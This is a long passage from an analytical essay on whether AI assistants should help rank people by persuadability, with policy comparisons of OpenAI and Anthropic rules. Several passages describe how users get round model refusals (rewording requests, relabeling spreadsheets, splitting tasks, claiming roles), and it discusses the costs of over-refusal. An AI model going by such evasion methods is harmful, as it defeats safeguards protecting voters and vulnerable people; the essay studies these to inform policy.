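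Honest campaigning is supposed to be able to decide elections. This is a better defence of targeted persuasion than saying it is too weak to matter, which a defender can't consistently say while also calling it valuable to democracy. A good speech or a free lift to the polling station can also decide a close election, and that doesn't make either of them wrong. In a close election, dishonest targeting does more harm and it matters more that rivals have similar tools. But closeness is a reason to refuse only if something else is wrong with the method.

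### "Others sell it anyway"

Campaigns that are refused help can often turn to another supplier. During the 2024 race, OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the Social Science Research Council notes that the Kennedy chatbot returned after switching to another company's model. But if the availability of other suppliers justified helping, it would also justify a pharmacist selling opioids to an addict who could buy them from a dealer.

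The argument from equal access depends on the claim that honest persuasion is acceptable, which the democratic argument tries to establish. If that claim holds, it matters that refusals most affect people who cannot pay for an alternative. Refusals also affect people who are candid about what they want. In a 2023 interview, *The case for more AI in politics*, Wilson explained that campaigns got around refusals by asking for a marketing email and adding the appeal for donations themselves. Wilson invests in campaign technology and stands to gain from looser rules, but the trick he describes is easy to copy.

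### When the betting firm asks

The democratic argument does not support helping the betting firm, because a customer who places another bet is not taking part in a public decision. The equal-access argument supports it only weakly. A small bookmaker may not be able to afford the analysts a large one employs, but gamblers gain nothing when more firms learn who will bet more after a bonus.

The argument about waste applies here too, since the firm saves money by not sending bonuses to people who would have bet anyway. But the measles calls benefit the families they persuade, whereas customers lose money, on average, on the extra bets they place. Refusing to help the firm therefore costs its shareholders money and may save its customers money.

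The objection to developers as arbiters has more force. Where gambling is legal, a developer who refuses all work for bookmakers imposes its own view of how adults should spend their money. The law protects advertising less than political speech, and The Future of Free Speech accepts that the American regulator may police concrete false claims in commercial speech. But a truthful bonus offer can still reach someone who cannot stop betting, so a rule against deception would not prevent the harm.

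The remaining argument is that an assistant should help with any lawful analysis. Where the law allows the betting firm to list its most persuadable customers, the assistant would then have to rank them, including those who have lost control of their gambling. Anyone who would withhold those names accepts that help should depend on more than whether the analysis is legal.

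## The case for helping on conditions

Supporters of the middle view think an assistant should help with some requests to identify persuadable people, refuse others, and often help with part of a request. They accept that a list can single people out by their weaknesses, and also that refusals do harm. They therefore have to say which features of a request should decide whether the assistant helps, and how it can judge those features from only a conversation and perhaps a file.

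### Five tests

The arguments for refusing and for helping suggest five tests.

1. The reasons test: do the scores measure how open people are to reasons, or do they pick out a weakness?
2. The naming test: does the user want results for groups or for named people?
3. The data test: did people give their data for this use, and does the analysis infer sensitive traits that they never disclosed?
4. The honesty test: will the message be truthful, and will it disclose who is behind it?
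5. The benefit test: would the people on the list be better off if the message worked, and can they decline?

An analyst can start the reasons test by looking at what drives the scores. If voters who told a canvasser that they worry about school buses respond to a leaflet about school buses, the leaflet is probably giving them reasons. If recently widowed voters respond to it most, it may be persuading them in some other way. Many traits fit both explanations. For example, people over 80 may respond to a letter about pensions because pensions matter to them or because they are easier to confuse. Deleting a suspicious column does not settle the question, because other columns can carry the same information. A betting firm that removes its "problem gambler" flag may still have a record of deposits made at four in the morning. Comparing the finished list with the whole customer base is more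 informative, because it shows whether people with known problems are overrepresented.

Results for groups expose individuals less, but only if the groups are large. Results for three households on one street effectively identify the people who live there.

The data test has two parts because an analysis can misuse information that people gave or create information that they did not. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI wants the model to comply, reasoning that reformatting what a user already has adds very little risk. That reasoning does not extend to a susceptibility score, because the user's file did not contain one.

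The honesty test covers the sender as well as the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts of Russian origin that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel, whose website carried misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. OpenAI defines such operations partly by whether they hide who is behind them or what those people intend. By that standard, a message can deceive people about who is talking to them even if every statement in it is true.

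The benefit test is easy to apply to a measles vaccine but hard to apply to an election, because an assistant would have to take a side to judge whether a voter would be better off supporting a candidate. In politics, the assistant can therefore check only whether people can decline, for example by closing the door or telling the campaign not to ring again.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a school-board candidate's volunteers have asked voters which local issues matter to them, and the campaign wants to know which precincts to visit with a signed leaflet about bus routes. This request does well on all five tests. If the campaign asks for names instead of precincts, the case for helping is weaker but still good, because these voters told a canvasser what they cared about. If the campaign keeps to precincts but replaces the voters' answers with anxiety levels inferred from their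 social media posts, the request fails the reasons test and the data test. If it changes only the name on the leaflet, to that of an invented parents' group, the assistant would do the same analysis as in the original request but would be helping to deceive people.

The betting firm's request fails the benefit test, and probably the reasons test as well. Removing customers who show signs of addiction would improve the list. The remaining customers would still lose money on average, though many adults accept that as the price of entertainment. The firm could do more by offering a deposit limit, a monthly cap on what a customer can pay in, instead of a bonus. If it ran a trial of that offer, it could use the same kind of model to find the customers who would gamble less if someone suggested a limit. Those customers would probably benefit, and they could turn the offer down.

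The health department's calls pass the honesty and benefit tests if the nurse says who she is and parents can say no without affecting their child's care. Parents gave the clinic their details so that it could look after their children, and a call about a missing vaccine is close to that purpose. If an analyst adds each family's religion, guessed from surnames, the request fails the data test even if the guess improves the ranking. If the script falsely implies that an unvaccinated child will lose a school place, the call is dishonest, and parents are no longer free to decline.

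### Where the tests conflict

The naming test conflicts with the benefit test in the health department's case. The request that most benefits the people on the list also requires their names, because nurses have to call them individually.

On a literal reading, the deposit-limit offer fails the reasons test, because the best list for it would be full of people with gambling problems. But anyone who wants to offer help with a weakness has to find the people who have it. The test makes better sense if it rules out only messages that rely on the weakness to persuade, such as a bonus that tempts someone who cannot stop gambling, and allows a suggestion to set a limit. An assistant that sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, so it needs to know what the firm will send.

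The reasons test can also conflict with the data test. To check whether people with dementia or gambling problems are over-represented on a list, an analyst needs to know who has those problems. An organisation that refuses to hold or infer this information protects its customers' privacy, but it cannot run the check.

Supporters of conditions therefore need a way to combine the tests. If failing any one of them meant a refusal, the health department would get no list. If an assistant counted passes, a betting firm could make up for targeting addicts by signing its emails honestly. It is more defensible to refuse any request that involves exploitation or deception, because each wrongs the person who gets the message whatever else is true of the request. The naming and data tests would then determine how much detail the assistant gives, and a large benefit could justify more. This still leaves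 a great deal to judgement. Developers who disagree about gambling will apply the benefit test differently, so the complaint that nobody elected them applies here too.

### One spreadsheet, three purposes

The main objection to helping on conditions is that an assistant has access only to the user's stated purpose. For example, a user might provide a spreadsheet with 20,000 rows and four columns and ask which people to contact next.

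| Column | Campaign | Marketing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Voter | Customer | Parent |
| Months since last activity | Since last voting | Since last bet | Since last clinic visit |
| Contacted? | Canvasser called | Bonus offered | Nurse rang |
| Acted? | Supports candidate | Placed a bet | Booked vaccination |

The numbers, code and ranking could be identical in all three versions. The only difference is in the headings, which the user typed.

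*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives an example of how much a request's wording can affect a model's response. When asked for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3 answered in full if the request read like an engineering exercise but refused if the same request began "Tell me how to". The paper concludes that a model should pay less attention to what the user seems to intend and more to what its answer would enable.

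That helps less with a contact list than with instructions for igniting something, which are dangerous whoever has them. The list's ranking is the same in all three versions of the spreadsheet, and the harm depends on what the user then sends.

Models also apply conditions inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Models with similar average safety differed a good deal in how often they stayed safe across all three versions of a task. Rewording the ambiguous version without changing its meaning could turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. Privacy and data misuse, the category closest to scoring people, was among those where models did worst. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped build the test and graded the answers, so its standard for safety shaped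 the results.

An assistant can check a user's stated purpose against other evidence. A file may contain columns that make no sense for a clinic, or a request may change in nature over a long conversation. This check will catch careless dishonest users but miss many careful ones, who can relabel a file, divide a job into harmless-looking parts or claim a role they do not have.

A user can evade conditions by disguising the purpose of a request. This is easiest when the assistant only explains or writes code, and harder when it drafts and sends the messages itself. A betting firm can call its customers "patients" while it asks for code, but it cannot easily keep this up when the assistant writes the messages, because at some point they have to mention betting.

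### Imagining everyone who might ask

Claude's constitution, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, offers a method for cases where a model cannot check who is asking. The model considers the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, then chooses the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. It should decline the most dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but help with tasks that do little harm even if most senders have bad intentions.

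The method turns a question about one stranger's honesty into a question about proportions, which a simple rule can express. Let p be the share of senders who would use the answer harmfully, and H the harm each of them would do with it. Let c be the share of that harm that a refusal would prevent, which is less than 1 if some of them would manage anyway. Let B be the benefit to each honest sender. Refusing is better than helping when

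p × c × H > (1 − p) × B

If p is 2 percent, 20 of every 1,000 senders would do harm. Refusing all 1,000 prevents some or all of that harm but denies the other 980 the benefit. If refusing prevents all the harm, it is the better policy only when H exceeds 49 times B (980 divided by 20). If it prevents only a quarter of the harm, H must exceed 196 times B. The table gives the break-even point for other values of p.

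| Share of harmful senders (p) | Refusal prevents all the harm (c = 1) | Refusal prevents a quarter (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 × B | 3,996 × B |
| 2% | 49 × B | 196 × B |
| 20% | 4 × B | 16 × B |
| 90% | 0.11 × B | 0.44 × B |

The size of c depends on what users can already do with other tools. Honest users can use those tools too, so B should include only what they would lose by having to switch. If a refusal sends honest and dishonest users alike to an equally good tool, it achieves nothing, though honest users lose almost nothing.

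Uncertainty about who is asking hardly matters in the betting firm's case. A firm that truthfully asks which customers will bet more after a bonus is already asking for help with something harmful, so p is high. The bottom row of the table then applies, and refusing can be right even when each list does only modest harm.

The health department's request is close to the low-risk end of the range. Few people have a harmful use for a list of families who would accept a vaccine if a nurse called, and in the earlier example a good list led to 70 more children being vaccinated. A list of unvaccinated families could still do harm if it reached someone who wanted to harass them or sell them a fake cure.

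Nobody has published a good estimate of p for campaigns, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare openly abusive requests are. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51 percent of those in the United States were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections, which would put the break-even point near 250 times B if a refusal prevented all the harm. But this ratio is uncertain, because 0.002 percent of the sample is only a handful of conversations. It also may not hold for people who ask for scores on named voters, since they are a small and unusual part of everyone who asks about elections, and the count misses users who hide a bad purpose well.

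The value of p also changes once people know the rule. *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of users who say they are nurses to argue that people learn which claims work and pass them on, so a model needs a procedure that "works even if users largely know what it is". Suppose that mentioning a health department is enough to obtain named scores, and that 100 dishonest users learn this and join the original 1,000 users. There are now 120 harmful senders and still 980 honest ones, so the break-even point falls from 49 times B to about 8 times B. A claim should therefore count for more when it is hard to fake. A long history of ordinary public-health work in the same account is better evidence than one sentence at the start of a conversation.

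Some people will object to the arithmetic because it weighs a benefit to the person asking against a harm to someone outside the conversation. A supporter of the rule can give that harm extra weight. If it counts three times as much, the break-even point of 49 falls to about 16. Anyone who thinks no amount of convenience for honest users can justify helping to ruin a gambler will reject the calculation whatever the weight.

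The constitution also treats a false context as shifting at least part of the responsibility for any harm onto the person who supplied it. Most people judge human helpers the same way. A locksmith who opens a flat for a man with a convincing forged lease is less to blame than one who never asks for a lease. This answers part of the case for refusing, which relied on the premise that someone who *knowingly* supplies the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it. But the shift affects only blame. The family whose flat the man burgles loses just as much, so H stays the same. And the locksmith is excused only if it was reasonable to believe the man, which is less likely once forged leases are common.

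### Forms of reply

An assistant that has doubts about a request for a list of persuadable people can ask a question, help with part of the task, give results for groups rather than individuals, or refuse openly.

Answering a question is little trouble for an honest user, but a dishonest one can lie, so "Do you plan to misuse this?" is worthless. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The company replaced that version in October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the new text, models should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. He describes this as part of discussing what users really want, which is different from vetting their motives.

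The best questions are ones the assistant would need to ask anyway. To rank people by persuadability, for example, an analyst has to know what the contact was. Asking about it also brings out the message, which the reasons and honesty tests depend on. The health department might get this reply:

> Yes, I can rank the families for your nurses. What did the nurses say in last year's calls, and did you choose at random which families to ring? If you did, I can estimate which kinds of families booked because of the call. I'm leaving out the column of religions guessed from surnames, because families didn't give you that information.

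In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, models giving partial help did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered it concretely than when they gave general answers on the risky topic. Those general answers were often unsafe even without step-by-step detail, because they could still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. A general essay on which gamblers respond to bonuses would have the same flaw. It might mention people who bet late at night or chase their losses, and a firm could use that to build a list of gamblers to target.

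Giving results for groups is one kind of partial help, and the break-even rule shows when it is worthwhile. In an invented example, group results give honest users 60 percent of the benefit of a named list and let harmful users do 20 percent of the harm. With p still at 2 percent and c at 1, a named list is the best policy when H is below 24.5 times B, group results are best when H is between 24.5 and 147 times B, and refusing is best above that. A middle range like this exists whenever partial help preserves a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, but it disappears if users can easily turn the group results back into names.

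The local campaign, which has only its voter file, might get a reply that combines group results with an offer of further help:

> This file shows who voted, but not how anyone responded to a visit, so any persuadability scores would be guesses and I've left them out. I can show you which precincts have the most people who vote regularly and are registered with neither party, as a rough guide to where to start. I can also help you plan a small test of your leaflet. If your canvassers noted which issues people raised, I can sort the names by issue.

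Sorting voters by issue produces a list of names, but it relies on what they chose to tell a canvasser, much as the Oregon letter about abortion relied on survey answers.

If an assistant openly refuses and explains what it is withholding and why, users can correct a misunderstanding or look elsewhere. Giving them a deliberately poor list without saying so might frustrate a bad user, but the assistant will sometimes misjudge an honest one. A health department given such a list would call the wrong families and never find out.

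The betting firm might get this reply:

> I won't rank your customers by how much more they bet after a bonus, because the top of that list is likely to include people who have lost control of their gambling. I can work out whether your bonuses earn more than they cost overall. I can also help you exclude customers who show signs of harm from every promotion.

Even the last offer is dual-use. The firm needs a list of those customers to keep them out of promotions, and a less careful firm could use the same list to choose whom to tempt. The assistant could reduce the risk by building the check into the mailing system, so that the system removes the names before a promotion goes out and never shows them to the marketing staff.

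## What AI developers' rules say

Developers' published rules already settle some of these questions. OpenAI's rules come close to requiring refusal when a request is political. Anthropic's are the closest to allowing help under certain conditions, and its current policy no longer has a specific rule against targeting individual voters. Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have their own rules, so what applies to ChatGPT or Claude may not apply to their assistants.

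AI developers set out their rules in two kinds of document, model specs and usage policies. A model spec describes how a developer's models should behave, and the developer trains the models to follow it. A model that follows the spec will refuse a request that conflicts with it, or give partial help. A usage policy covers what customers may do with the models. Customers who break it may get the answer they wanted but lose their accounts later. OpenAI leaves spam and scams mainly to safeguards outside the model, because these misuses depend on what people do with an answer. Contact lists raise the same difficulty, since a ranking of voters could go to a campaign manager or to a political scientist who won't contact the voters.

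### OpenAI's rule on political persuasion

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to provide advice, instructions or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The rule has "root" authority, the highest of five levels. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change many default behaviours, but no customer can switch off a root rule, nor can OpenAI through its instructions to a model in a particular product. Most other root rules concern matters such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law.

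OpenAI gives three examples of requests that break the rule. One user asks how to turn Indian voters against their government. Another wants a campaign advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, and a third wants a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Models may still write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as it does not exploit the particular characteristics of a person or group.

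"Manipulate" has a wider meaning here than in Susser and colleagues' account, which covers only hidden influence. Only the advertisement about China plays on an emotion. The other two requests specify a goal and an audience, and an honest argument could satisfy either. OpenAI's stated reason fits the wider meaning. As its models become more persuasive, the company is taking "a cautious approach" by restricting help with "strategies and messaging targeted at specific audiences". So in politics, OpenAI objects to the targeting, even if the message exploits no one.

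The example about India also shows how hard it is to tell a specific group from a broad audience. India has more than 900 million voters. Yet OpenAI approves of a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in the coming election, though its audience is also a whole electorate. The difference may be that one user wants a strategy and the other wants a speech, but OpenAI does not explain why it treats the two requests differently.

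OpenAI also gives examples of how a model should reply. If a user wants a letter that turns his neighbour John against the mayor by playing on John's insecurities, the model should decline and offer a persuasive letter not aimed at John. If a user wants posts that stir up anti-government feeling among British 18- to 25-year-olds by stressing their economic anxieties, the model should offer posts about the economy for a general audience.

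In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. He has consented to persuasion, and he is the only person it would affect. OpenAI still wants the model to decline to tailor its case to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The rule therefore gives honest users less help in order to stop dishonest ones. The model may offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to the man's interests. The line between this and tailoring is a fine one, since the approved answer still picks out topics that might matter to a parent of young daughters.

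All these conversations are about what to say to people. A campaign that asks which voters are persuadable wants to know whom to contact, and it may already have its message. A contact list is part of a strategy, so a cautious model might refuse for the reason OpenAI gives. But a list contains no persuasion, and someone could just as sensibly read the rule as covering only tailoring messages. Models also do not always follow the rule. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than its average of 79 percent across the audit's tests of OpenAI's Spec.

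OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with public preferences. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings matched about 80 percent of the time, and political content was one of the areas where they diverged most. OpenAI held back from larger changes partly because people had judged individual answers without necessarily considering wider effects, such as "scaled targeted political persuasion". That concern is reasonable, because one letter to one neighbour looks harmless and a million such letters might not. But OpenAI was also relying on its own judgement in an area where the public was less inclined to agree with it, which is what critics of developers as arbiters object to.

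The political rule may have changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision of the Spec on 18 December 2025, which mainly added principles for teenage users, and another on 18 August 2026, which covered teenagers again and how models should handle false premises. Neither description mentions the political rule. OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026, changing its guidance on asking users what they want.

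### Sorting a file the user already has

Another root rule in the October 2025 Spec bars models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. What counts as private depends partly on the context. A model should give the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number. If a user asks for the home addresses and credit card details of everyone at a company, the model should decline and suggest another way to approach the company.

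This rule mostly concerns people who want a model to find information they don't have. A campaign that uploads its voter file already has the names and addresses, but not an estimate of how each voter would respond to a call. OpenAI does not say whether such an estimate counts as private information.

The campaign might also appeal to an exception in OpenAI's rules that lets models transform or analyse material a user supplies, even when they would normally withhold the result. OpenAI lists classifying among the permitted tasks, and scoring voters could look like classifying the campaign's own file.

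It is unclear whether the exception applies to the political rule. The exception covers "restricted or sensitive content", and OpenAI prints the political rule under the heading "Restricted content". But OpenAI's examples of restricted content are information hazards and sensitive personal data, which are quite different from political persuasion. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, also associates restricted content with those two examples and lists the political rule separately. This is only weak evidence that the exception excludes the political rule, because the commentary is one reader's summary of an older text.

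Even on the broader reading, the exception doesn't lift the political rule for susceptibility scores or targeted messages, because a model that relies on it should output only material drawn from the user's own input and should not infer missing parts. The model can sort the campaign's file by the issues that canvassers recorded, but a susceptibility score or a letter to the voters at the top of the list would be new information.

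### What campaigns may do with ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. The policies already contained this clause in November 2025, and the company's summary of its latest changes includes nothing about campaigns.

OpenAI bans the use of ChatGPT for political campaigning, but its help page for campaigns defines this narrowly, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, summarise polls, write code, draft speeches for a person to deliver, and analyse data, for example to plan a budget or study trends. But nobody may use it to assess which voter "or audience" should receive which message, so the ban covers groups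 as well as named people. The rules also prohibit producing messages for separate segments of the electorate, even if a human checks each one before it goes out. OpenAI published essentially the same rules in June 2026.

Analysing data is hard to distinguish from choosing an audience. Suppose the school-board campaign has tested its leaflet about bus routes on a random sample of voters and now asks ChatGPT for help with the results.

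| The campaign asks ChatGPT to | Status under OpenAI's campaign rules |
|---|---|
| Summarise the results by age and neighbourhood | Permitted as data analysis |
| Report where the leaflet raised support most | Probably permitted as trend analysis |
| Write code that estimates the effect on each voter | Unclear: campaigns may get help with coding, but not with choosing recipients |
| Recommend which precincts should get the leaflet | Forbidden as choosing an audience |
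| Rank named voters for the leaflet | Forbidden as choosing individuals |

The second answer nearly provides the fourth. If the leaflet raised support most in three precincts near the primary school, a campaign can work out where to send it without ChatGPT. The ban makes more difference to a ranking of named voters, which can depend on dozens of traits, but a campaign with working code can produce that ranking without sending ChatGPT any names.

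A campaign with only one script and too few volunteers to call everyone has to choose which voters to contact, but not which message to give them. OpenAI also prohibits using its products to "determine which individuals should receive particular messages", which, read strictly, covers choosing who hears the only script. However, OpenAI's practical test suggests that this choice is allowed. It tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or that automates their distribution, and a ranked list for volunteers who knock on doors does neither. OpenAI describes its examples as incomplete, so a campaign that wants to keep its account would be wise to assume the stricter reading.

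OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October) does not resolve this. Its list of permitted campaign work includes briefings, planning, translation and administration but omits data analysis, probably because the list is shorter. OpenAI says there that the ban on campaign messaging applies while the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies develop norms for using AI in politics. This suggests that the company sees the ban as provisional, although it sets no date for reviewing it.

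These rules put OpenAI closest to refusing in politics, because they apply even when the message is honest. The Oregon group that wrote to supporters of abortion rights told them a true and relevant fact about their senator, but it would not be allowed to use ChatGPT to choose the recipients of such a letter or to produce the letter for distribution. The group could still ask ChatGPT to summarise its survey, so OpenAI's rules do not amount to a flat refusal.

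### OpenAI's rules outside politics

The Model Spec's political rule does not protect gamblers or patients. In the Spec's overview, OpenAI makes a broader commitment to prevent people from using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That commitment would seem to cover a betting firm that uses bonuses to target people who cannot stop gambling. But OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers, and the direct instructions to its models come later. Those instructions include the political rule, which applies the commitment to elections, but no equivalent rule for commerce.

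OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers to use its products to manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or engage in "real money gambling". The gambling ban plainly covers a user who wants ChatGPT to place bets. OpenAI does not define the phrase, so it may also cover a licensed bookmaker that wants an analysis of its bonus offers. If it does, the bookmaker also could not use ChatGPT to find customers who might accept a deposit limit, although that would probably help those customers.

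OpenAI's privacy rules prohibit the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give profiling as an example. An uplift model evaluates individuals by their traits, so a literal reading would rule out susceptibility scores for any purpose. It would also rule out the health department's measles list and Kou's simple rule for choosing patients for blood-pressure monitoring.

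OpenAI probably does not intend to forbid all of this. Businesses and clinics sort people by their traits every day, and the company's other examples, social scoring and inferring sensitive attributes, suggest a narrower aim. But OpenAI repeats the prohibition on its help page for campaigns, which suggests that it does apply to scoring voters. A health department has no such guidance. It also has to consider a separate ban on profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation, and a child's vaccination record is sensitive.

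The department could work around the uncertainty by using results for large groups of families instead of classifying individuals, though the nurses would still have to decide whom to phone. It could also seek an exception from OpenAI, which grants them case by case to approved partners whose work benefits society and has suitable safeguards. A national health service might get one, but a county clinic with 4,000 families to reach may not find it worth applying.

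### Anthropic's changing rules on campaigns

Anthropic began with a broad ban on campaigning and has narrowed it in stages. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". The ban appeared in a list of forbidden business uses, so it did not clearly apply to a volunteer with a personal account.

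Anthropic kept its ban on campaigning through 2024 and relaxed it in a policy that took effect on 15 September 2025. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, the company replaced its blanket prohibitions on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, after users complained that the old rules hindered legitimate research and writing.

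One of the new restrictions, Anthropic's ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", applied whether or not anyone was deceived. This rule applies more directly to identifying persuadable voters than any other that either company has written. It appears to cover choosing whom to contact as well as tailoring messages, so a school-board campaign could not have used Claude to score its voter file, even if it planned to send every voter it selected the same truthful leaflet. Results for whole precincts would probably have been acceptable, because a precinct is not an individual. The clause did not apply to betting firms or health departments.

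Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* doesn't include that clause. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current text to 12 November 2026, nine days after the American midterm elections. Anthropic also cut "or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities" from the 2025 heading above the clause, keeping only the part about not undermining democratic processes, so the removal looks deliberate. The policy gives no reason for it. One guess is that Anthropic decided its rules against deception were enough. Another is that it decided the clause, like the earlier ban, blocked too much legitimate work.

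A usage policy governs customers, so Claude may still refuse to score voters despite the change. Claude's constitution guides the model's own decisions, partly by having it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request. But a campaign that gets Claude to produce the scores no longer breaks a rule specifically against doing so.

### What Anthropic still forbids

Anthropic's remaining rules resemble some of the tests that supporters of conditional help might use, most closely the honesty test. Customers may not spread false information about candidates or voting, hide who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion, or send voters mass automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. The school-board campaign could therefore use Claude to prepare its signed leaflet, but not one in the name of an invented parents' group.

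Two other rules resemble the reasons test. Anthropic forbids "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including on the basis of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and gives predatory lending as an example. It also forbids products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. Under a separate rule, customers may not build or support systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A campaign that estimated voters' anxiety from their social media posts would seem to break that rule even before contacting any of them.

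The policy protects privacy less well. Customers may not use Claude to score people on their "trustworthiness or social behavior" without notification or consent. Being persuadable is different from being trustworthy, and Anthropic does not explain whether social behaviour includes how often someone votes or bets. The 2023 rule for businesses was stricter, because it prohibited such scores with no exception for notice or consent. Anthropic now also exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis from this part of the policy, much as the naming test favours results for groups.

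Anthropic's policy gives only limited support to Rubinstein's complaint that data firms combine scattered records into secret files. It prohibits combining data from several sources to build profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties without people's knowledge and agreement, but only when the profiles serve another use that the policy forbids. A data firm that adds shopping records to a voter file for an honest campaign may therefore be within the rules.

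Anthropic prohibits efforts to suppress turnout "through deception or intimidation". That rule may not cover a campaign that uses an uplift model to find which of its opponent's supporters would stay at home after seeing a discouraging but accurate advertisement, since this involves neither a lie nor a threat. OpenAI's ban on demobilisation is not limited to deception or intimidation.

Tighter limits may apply when Claude acts as an agent, carrying out a series of tasks with access to files and other software. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibited customers from using agents to create profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". Debt and bereavement are personal circumstances, so this would rule out some of the most worrying lists of persuadable people, even if every message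 sent to them were truthful. But the guidance predates the current policy, which requires only that uses of agents follow the same rules as other uses.

Neither company's policy fully settles the hardest case, in which the betting firm's uplift model puts problem gamblers at the top of a list even though the firm didn't ask for them. The bonus offer they receive may be truthful. If the firm knows who is on the list and sends the offer anyway, that is hard to describe as anything but exploiting a vulnerability, which both companies forbid. If the firm never checks, the answer depends largely on whether exploitation has to be intentional, which neither policy specifies. Anthropic also states that it does not prohibit any industry as such, so a bookmaker may use Claude for other work and may be able to target customers who show no sign of harm.

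Anthropic's rules are more permissive than OpenAI's for the health department. A truthful call about a missing vaccine deceives nobody and exploits no weakness. Anthropic does place extra requirements on high-risk recommendations, including decisions about "triage or waitlist priority". A qualified person must review these, and the people affected must be told that AI was involved. A list of families to call is probably not triage, because any family can book a vaccination without being called. If the requirements did apply, a nurse could meet them by checking the list and telling parents how the clinic chose whom to call.

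The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules apply to the three requests, with separate rows for a campaign that wants named voters and one that wants precincts. The OpenAI entries combine its October 2025 Model Spec, November 2026 usage policy and campaign help page. The Anthropic entries are based on its November 2026 usage policy.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign wants scores for named voters | Forbids choosing who gets which message. **Unclear** for a door-knocking list with a single script | No specific ban if the campaign is honest and exploits no weakness. **Unclear** whether voting history is "social behavior" |
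| Campaign wants results for precincts | Permits analysis, but forbids recommending which precincts get a message | Permits, on the same conditions |
| Betting firm wants customers who will bet more after a bonus | Forbids exploiting vulnerabilities. **Unclear** whether the gambling ban covers all marketing analysis | Forbids exploiting vulnerable people. **Unclear** if the firm never checks who is on the list, or excludes people at risk |
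| Health department wants families who would accept a vaccine after a call | **Unclear**: a literal reading of the ban on classifying individuals forbids it | Probably permits. **Unclear** whether the firm rules on medical triage apply |
| Closest position | Refusing in politics; helping on conditions elsewhere | Helping on conditions |

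## Whether campaigns can find and move persuadable voters

OpenAI forbids campaigns to use its products to choose which voters get which message. If that choice can't change votes, the rule doesn't protect voters, and small campaigns lose little by it. Selecting voters and tailoring messages to them need separate evidence, because either can work without the other.

Campaigns have occasionally found persuadable voters, but only after expensive surveys or trials. Tailored messages have usually been little more persuasive than a good message written for everyone. Conversations with AI models can shift opinions by several points in a survey, mostly because of the arguments in those conversations, but the shift was far smaller in a test over eight weeks of everyday use.

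### What a campaign contact achieves

The strongest evidence on selecting persuadable voters comes from randomised field experiments on real campaigns' contact with voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies with nine new ones. The campaigns chose whom to contact, so the results show how well ordinary targeting works. In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election gained an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people reached. The most optimistic reading of the same data is one vote for every 175.

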